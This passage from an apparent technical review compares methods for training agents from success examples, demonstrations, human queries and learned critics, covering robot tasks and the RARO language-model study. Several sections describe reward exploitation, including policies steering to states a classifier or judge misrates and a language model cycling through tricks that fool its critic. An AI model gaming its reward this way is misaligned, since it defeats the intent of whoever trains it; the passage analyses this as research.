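The two fractions measure how much more often the best policy and the trained policy visit a state than the buffer does. Suppose a wrong state makes up 0.1 percent of the buffer and has a learned reward of 1 instead of 0, while every other reward is exact. The average error is only 0.001. If the agent can reach that state sooner than it can open the drawer, the best policy under the learned reward goes there and may stay for 90 percent of the episode. It then visits the state 900 times as often as the buffer does and loses nearly all the true reward it could have earned.

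This is also the mathematical reason to retrain the classifier. If a tenth of the buffer comes from the current policy, no state can be more than ten times as common under that policy as in the buffer, so the second fraction is at most 10. If the classifier is frozen, the second fraction has no such limit. The first fraction stays large until the agent has visited the states on the way to success, and DAC's hovering arm never visited them.

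The inequality also requires ε to be the error against the true reward, which nobody can measure without knowing which states are successes. A discriminator's training loss measures only how well it separates examples from the agent's states. When GAIL's discriminator memorised the positions of the extra blocks, it separated the two sets perfectly but gave successful attempts a low reward.

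## When are success examples a better choice than demonstrations, labelled failures or a ready-made judge?

Success examples suit tasks that end in a recognisable, lasting state which the agent would rarely reach by chance. For tasks with no such end state, such as running, demonstrations are a better choice. If a program can check success reliably and the agent already succeeds occasionally, that check is probably better than either success examples or demonstrations. Labelled failures seem to add little, but a person who answers a few dozen questions during training can help a lot. These conclusions rest mostly on tests that cover only two or three tasks each, so they may not hold for other tasks.

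### Adding the steps that led to success

A demonstration of opening a drawer ends in the same state that a success example shows, but also includes the states leading up to it. In two studies, these extra states made the results worse, although one would expect them to help.

Eysenbach and colleagues found that RCE performed worse when trained on random states from expert demonstrations than when trained on success examples. This is expected from RCE's derivation, which treats every example as a solved state. An image of the gripper halfway through closing a drawer therefore trains the classifier to output 1 for that state.

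SQIL also did worse, which is more surprising because Reddy and colleagues designed it for demonstrations. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that SQIL "may actually be solving a version of example based control". However, they tested their own modification of SQIL, so this result is weak evidence about how well the original 2019 version learns from demonstrations.

Ablett and colleagues also saw peak performance fall when they added expert steps to their success examples. They tested this on restacking blocks and inserting a block into a slot, adding either the expert's states alone or both its states and actions. Poor demonstrations probably didn't cause the drop, because the steps came from the best policies in their main experiments.

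They suspect that the agent exploits the reward, because intermediate states earn as much as final ones. Suppose that holding the handle of a closed drawer makes up 10 percent of the demonstrations and 2 percent of the buffer, while open drawers make up 20 percent of the demonstrations and 1 percent of the buffer. SQIL's average label is then 0.83 for holding the handle and 0.95 for an open drawer. With γ = 0.99, holding the handle forever has a value of 83 and an open drawer has a value of 95. A clumsy pull that takes 10 steps, earns nothing on the way and half the time leaves the agent still holding the handle has a value of about 81, so the agent does better to keep holding the handle. If all the examples show open drawers, holding the handle earns nothing and pulling is clearly better.

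The effect should weaken as the agent keeps holding the handle, because those states accumulate in the buffer. Once they make up 10 percent of it, their label falls to 0.5 and pulling becomes worthwhile again. Demonstrations would then slow the agent down but not stop it, though in a test of fixed length this could still look like a lower peak.

A simpler possible cause is that the trajectory steps share a batch with the success examples, which would give each success example less weight than before. The published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

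The test also put demonstrations at a disadvantage, because the agent was already practising auxiliary tasks that helped guide it to the goal. An agent without those tasks might have gained more from seeing whole trajectories. Ablett and colleagues conclude that imitation learning "can be significantly improved by switching to example-based control". That is a strong conclusion to draw from two tasks, and their abstract more cautiously calls the results preliminary.

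The argument about intermediate states doesn't apply to many of the tasks on which DAC and SQIL were first tested. A simulated running robot has no final state that counts as success, and neither does a car driving round a circuit. In both tasks, the agent should keep reproducing every state in a good run, so it is right to reward them all equally.

Success examples are a poor fit for such tasks because the objective rewards staying in solved states, and a robot can't stay in mid-stride. One could supply examples from every phase of the stride, but they would amount to a demonstration without the order of the steps.

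Demonstrations also have an advantage when it matters how the agent reaches the goal. A recording of somebody hammering shows that the robot should keep hold of the hammer, which a picture of a nail in a board can't. An agent that imitates the recording earns less reward for throwing the hammer, because the demonstrations contain no states in which the hammer has been thrown.

Someone who already has demonstrations of a task with a clear end state can use their endings as success examples. Ablett and colleagues took the final states of existing recordings for the block tasks. For the simulated hand, Eysenbach and colleagues drew examples from the last 50 observations of each human demonstration. Someone who can set up the finished state directly has little reason to record new demonstrations just for their endings.

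### A correct reward that the agent never receives

If a sensor or a program can detect success, the agent can train without examples on a true reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which has no errors to exploit. Ablett and colleagues tested this on the same two block tasks. They kept the auxiliary tasks and the value penalty, but they had no success examples to average, so they based the penalty's upper limit on the highest return possible in theory. The agent never completed either task, and it did worse than with any other form of feedback.

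The true reward was correct, but it probably failed because it gives no guidance until the first success.

SQIL trains its Q-values on the success examples from the start, which also tends to raise the network's estimates for similar states, such as one where the block is just above the slot. These estimates can be wrong, but they give the policy higher-valued states to move toward.

Ablett and colleagues compare this with earlier studies in which a buffer of demonstrations made reinforcement learning much more efficient. They suggest a buffer of success examples may have a similar effect. If so, someone with both a sensor and success examples should probably use both, storing the examples in the buffer with the true reward of 1. The test did not include that combination.

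Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, found a similar pattern on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm saw only camera images. They ran each method five times per task. With a true reward of 1 or 0, the arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster in only some runs. It failed to open a cabinet door in all but one run and failed to pick up a tennis ball in most runs. Their best method, which used some answers from a person and only 10 initial success images per task, did better on all three.

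A written reward for partial progress can measure the wrong thing. Singh and colleagues tried to teach a real robot arm to drape a cloth over a box by rewarding it for bringing the gripper closer to its final position. The gripper moved straight to that position, but the cloth wasn't draped over the box. A reward for draping has to depend on the shape of the cloth, which is hard to write as a formula but easy to show in a photograph.

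### What labelled failures add

All three methods already label the agent's own data 0, so deliberately labelling some states as failures adds information only if the new labels are more accurate than those 0s.

Failure labels can be inaccurate for RCE. This may be why RCE gained nothing on hammering and got worse at door opening when Eysenbach and colleagues labelled initial states as failures. Suppose the policy has learned to open the door after 50 steps and keep it open. With γ = 0.99, the correct odds at the start of the episode are about 0.61, so the classifier should output about 0.38 there. Labelling that state 0 pushes the output below this value and lowers the training targets of any step that leads back to such a state.

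DAC's discriminator classifies only the current state, so 0 would be a correct label for a closed drawer. But adding that labelled example would be redundant, because the buffer is already full of closed-drawer states labelled 0.

Singh and colleagues use a person's time differently, by asking about states the agent has actually reached. They started from VICE, which according to them usually needs millions of steps and, when the agent learns from images, around 50,000 success examples. They reduced the number of steps by training on old data from the buffer, which makes their version very similar to DAC. To reduce the number of examples, they added questions to a person. The combined method, VICE-RAQ (for "reinforcement learning with active queries"), works as follows:

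1. The agent trains on a reward from the classifier, which learns to separate the success images from images in the buffer.
2. At fixed intervals, the algorithm looks through the states the agent has visited since the last question and picks the one with the highest predicted success.
3. A person looks at that image and answers whether the task is done.
4. If the answer is yes, the algorithm adds the image to the success examples. If the answer is no, it adds nothing, because the image is already in the buffer with the label 0.

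A common strategy in this kind of learning is to ask for labels on the states where the classifier is least certain. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. They argue that the policy is trained to reach states with high predicted success, so it exploits failures that the classifier misclassifies as successes. Asking for labels on the states with the highest predictions finds those errors.

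This argument fits the simpler method, RAQ, better than VICE-RAQ. In RAQ, the classifier trains only on labelled images, so a "no" adds a failure that was missing from its data. In VICE-RAQ, a "no" changes nothing, so any benefit from the questions must come from the "yes" answers.

A single "yes" from a person can make a large difference. Suppose there are 80 success examples and 6,000 states in the buffer, and the robot has reached a successful state unlike any of the examples. That state's density ratio ρ is 0, so the classifier learns to treat it as a failure. Once the person confirms it as a success, the state makes up 1/81 of the examples but only 1/6,000 of the buffer, so ρ rises to 74. The higher ratio gives the robot a reason to return to that state, though the ratio falls again as it does.

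The new examples also come from the agent's own experience, which partly corrects the bias from the habits of whoever made the original examples. If a robot has put something on the low shelf and the person confirms that this counts as tidy, low shelves become more common among the examples. The correction is only partial because the algorithm never requests a label for a kind of success that the classifier always rates poorly. RCE gained nothing from fresh examples during training, perhaps because they were made in the same way as the old ones.

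### Three tasks on a real robot

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a real robot arm that received only camera images, without the positions of its own joints or gripper. It had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Each task had 80 success examples. The table gives the success rate over ten trials. "Fixed classifier" means a classifier trained before the robot started learning and never updated.

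| | Push mug | Drape cloth | Shelve book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the person | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Time on the robot | 90 minutes | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAQ (questions only) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE (buffer only) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited. The questions alone succeeded at the tasks where the buffer alone failed, and vice versa. RAQ's failure at shelving the book is the clearest evidence against relying on labelled failures. Its 75 answers could cover very few of the ways a book can miss the slot, whereas the buffer contained thousands.

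The ranking of VICE and RAQ is less certain. In simulation, VICE solved the mug task in all five runs with 10 success images, yet on the real robot it failed completely with 80. Ten trials per task also don't show how much the results would vary if the robot relearned each task from scratch.

Putting the book on the shelf is one of the few tests in this field where success can take clearly different forms. The shelf had several empty slots, and the examples showed books in more than one of them. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot, which is what most people would want. Its starting position varied, so it probably used several slots during training, which would have kept the slots' density ratios fairly even. A robot that always started next to the same slot would have filled its buffer with visits to that slot and might have begun to favour the others.

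Singh and colleagues also smoothed the classifier with mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. For example, a blend of 30 percent success image and 70 percent buffer image has the label 0.3. Like DAC's gradient penalty, mixup makes the reward rise gradually towards success instead of jumping at the last moment. It helped greatly on the simulated door and ball tasks but slightly hurt performance on the mug task.

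VICE-RAQ needs somebody to be available throughout training. For the mug task, that person had to answer a question about every four minutes for an hour and a half. The real arm that opened a drawer needed no more labels once it had its examples. However, it could track the drawer with a marker, while the arm in the VICE-RAQ tests had to learn from images what success looked like.

### How accurate does a ready-made judge have to be?

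A person can avoid collecting examples by using a ready-made judge, such as a vision-language model that receives a camera image and the question "Is the drawer open?" Because the model has learned what an open drawer looks like from many other images, it might ignore a lamp in the background that a classifier trained on 80 photographs could easily mistake for part of the goal.

But a judge can be accurate on average and still give a poor reward, because success is rare early in training. Suppose the judge correctly labels 99 percent of successes and 99 percent of failures, and the drawer is open in 100 of the 10,000 states in the buffer. The judge rewards 99 of the open drawers but also 99 of the 9,900 closed ones, so half of all rewards go to failures.

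If these errors are random, they average out over many visits and do little harm. Consistent errors matter much more. If the judge wrongly reports success whenever the gripper hides the drawer from the camera, the policy can learn to hold the gripper there. A ready-made judge that never trains on the agent's states has the same weakness as the fixed classifier in the table above, although it starts with far more knowledge. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. A better test would measure how often it is wrong on the states that a policy reaches after training on its output.

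Success examples can also correct a ready-made judge. One could continue training the judge on the examples and the agent's own states, rather than train a new classifier from scratch. This would combine the judge's general knowledge with DAC's repeated retraining on whatever the agent does. Language-model researchers have tried a version of this.

### Learning to reason from good answers

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained language models to reason using only questions and expert answers. They call the answers demonstrations, but the answers leave out the reasoning that led to them, so in this respect they are more like success examples. The model has to find its own chain of reasoning that ends in an answer as good as the expert's.

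Cai and colleagues compared several ways of using the answers on three tasks: Countdown, where the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems; and writing a poem. A program can check the answers to the two mathematical tasks, so they could also train a model with this check as the reward.

Three of the methods resemble DAC, SQIL and RCE, though only loosely:

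- **RARO**, their own method, is closest to DAC. A critic learns to tell expert answers from the model's answers, and the model earns a reward for fooling it.
- **Iterative DPO** is closest to SQIL because its labels are fixed. In every pair of answers, it treats the expert's as the better one and the model's as the worse one, whatever they contain.
- **RL-Logit** is closest to RCE. It rewards a chain of reasoning according to how probable the expert's answer is after it, so the reward is a prediction of reaching the example.

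The table compares them with the untrained model and with supervised copying of the answers. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters and the other two had 7 billion. For poems, the figure is how often another language model, GPT-5, chose the model's poem over the expert's.

| | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poems, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
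| Supervised copying | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RL-Logit | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Automatic check | 57.7% | 66.2% | none available |

The automatic check gave the best results wherever it was available. RARO came close on Countdown, though it needed more training to reach a given score, and was nearly nine points behind on DeepMath. A true reward of 1 or 0 had failed completely on the block tasks but worked well here, probably because the language models already succeeded sometimes. Even a model that solves 2 percent of puzzles has about a 28 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, if all the puzzles are equally hard. A robot arm that moves at random might never insert the block.

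Iterative DPO may have scored low on DeepMath because it treated correct answers as failures. Training started from the supervised model, which solved 42 percent of the test problems, so many of the answers labelled as worse were probably correct, and the model learned to avoid them. RL-Logit has a different weakness. A good poem can take many forms, so the probability of one particular poem is a poor measure of whether the reasoning before it was useful. Cai and colleagues suspect that on Countdown, the untrained model's probabilities weren't informative enough to learn from.

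### Why the critic worked better here than on robots

RARO, the method most like DAC, did best on language tasks, while DAC was usually weaker than both SQIL and RCE on robot tasks. RARO's critic has several advantages that a robot's discriminator lacks, so its success doesn't mean that DAC would do better on a robot than the benchmarks suggest.

The critic is the same pretrained language model as the policy. It reasons before it decides, so it can check an answer's arithmetic instead of relying on differences in style. When Cai and colleagues removed this reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 35.9 percent, about the same as with supervised copying. RARO therefore depends partly on what the critic learned before it was trained on expert answers.

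The critic also compares the model's answer with an expert answer to the same question. An earlier version was given one answer at a time and had to label it "expert" or "model". As the model improved, those labels and the rewards became close to random. Judging answers one at a time gave 36.9 percent.

The final version also lets the critic declare a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0 for choosing the wrong one and a fixed amount for a tie. If a tie earns 0.55, one of the values tested, the critic does best to choose an answer only when that choice is more than 55 percent likely to be right. The model also gets a fixed reward for a tie, so an answer as good as the expert's earns a steady reward instead of a random 1 or 0. With ties, the critic doesn't have to treat a good answer as a failure just because the model wrote it, a problem with both SQIL's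 fixed labels and DAC's discriminator. Without ties, accuracy was 38.6 percent.

RARO needs protection against reward exploitation too. Cai and colleagues saw the model cycle through a fixed set of tricks that exploited the critic, returning to an old one once the critic no longer detected it. They therefore draw half of the critic's training pairs from a buffer of all the model's past answers. Removing this buffer reduced accuracy to 35.4 percent, the largest drop of any change they tried. DAC also trains its discriminator on old data, originally to reduce interaction with the environment, and this may protect it from similar cycling.

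Unlike fixed labels, a learned critic is also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the smallest model write 16 answers to each DeepMath question and used the critic to pick a winner in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 53.6 percent. They note that Sun and van der Schaar had earlier used a classifier trained on expert answers to choose the best of several answers, but without training the classifier and the model jointly.

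The results on poems are the most relevant to tasks that no program can check, but also the least certain. During training, the rewards of the critic and the model fluctuated, as did the score on held-out poems, though that score rose overall. It isn't clear what the critic was rewarding, since its preferences could differ greatly between stages of training. The method trains without a ready-made judge, but the evidence that the poems improved comes from one, GPT-5.
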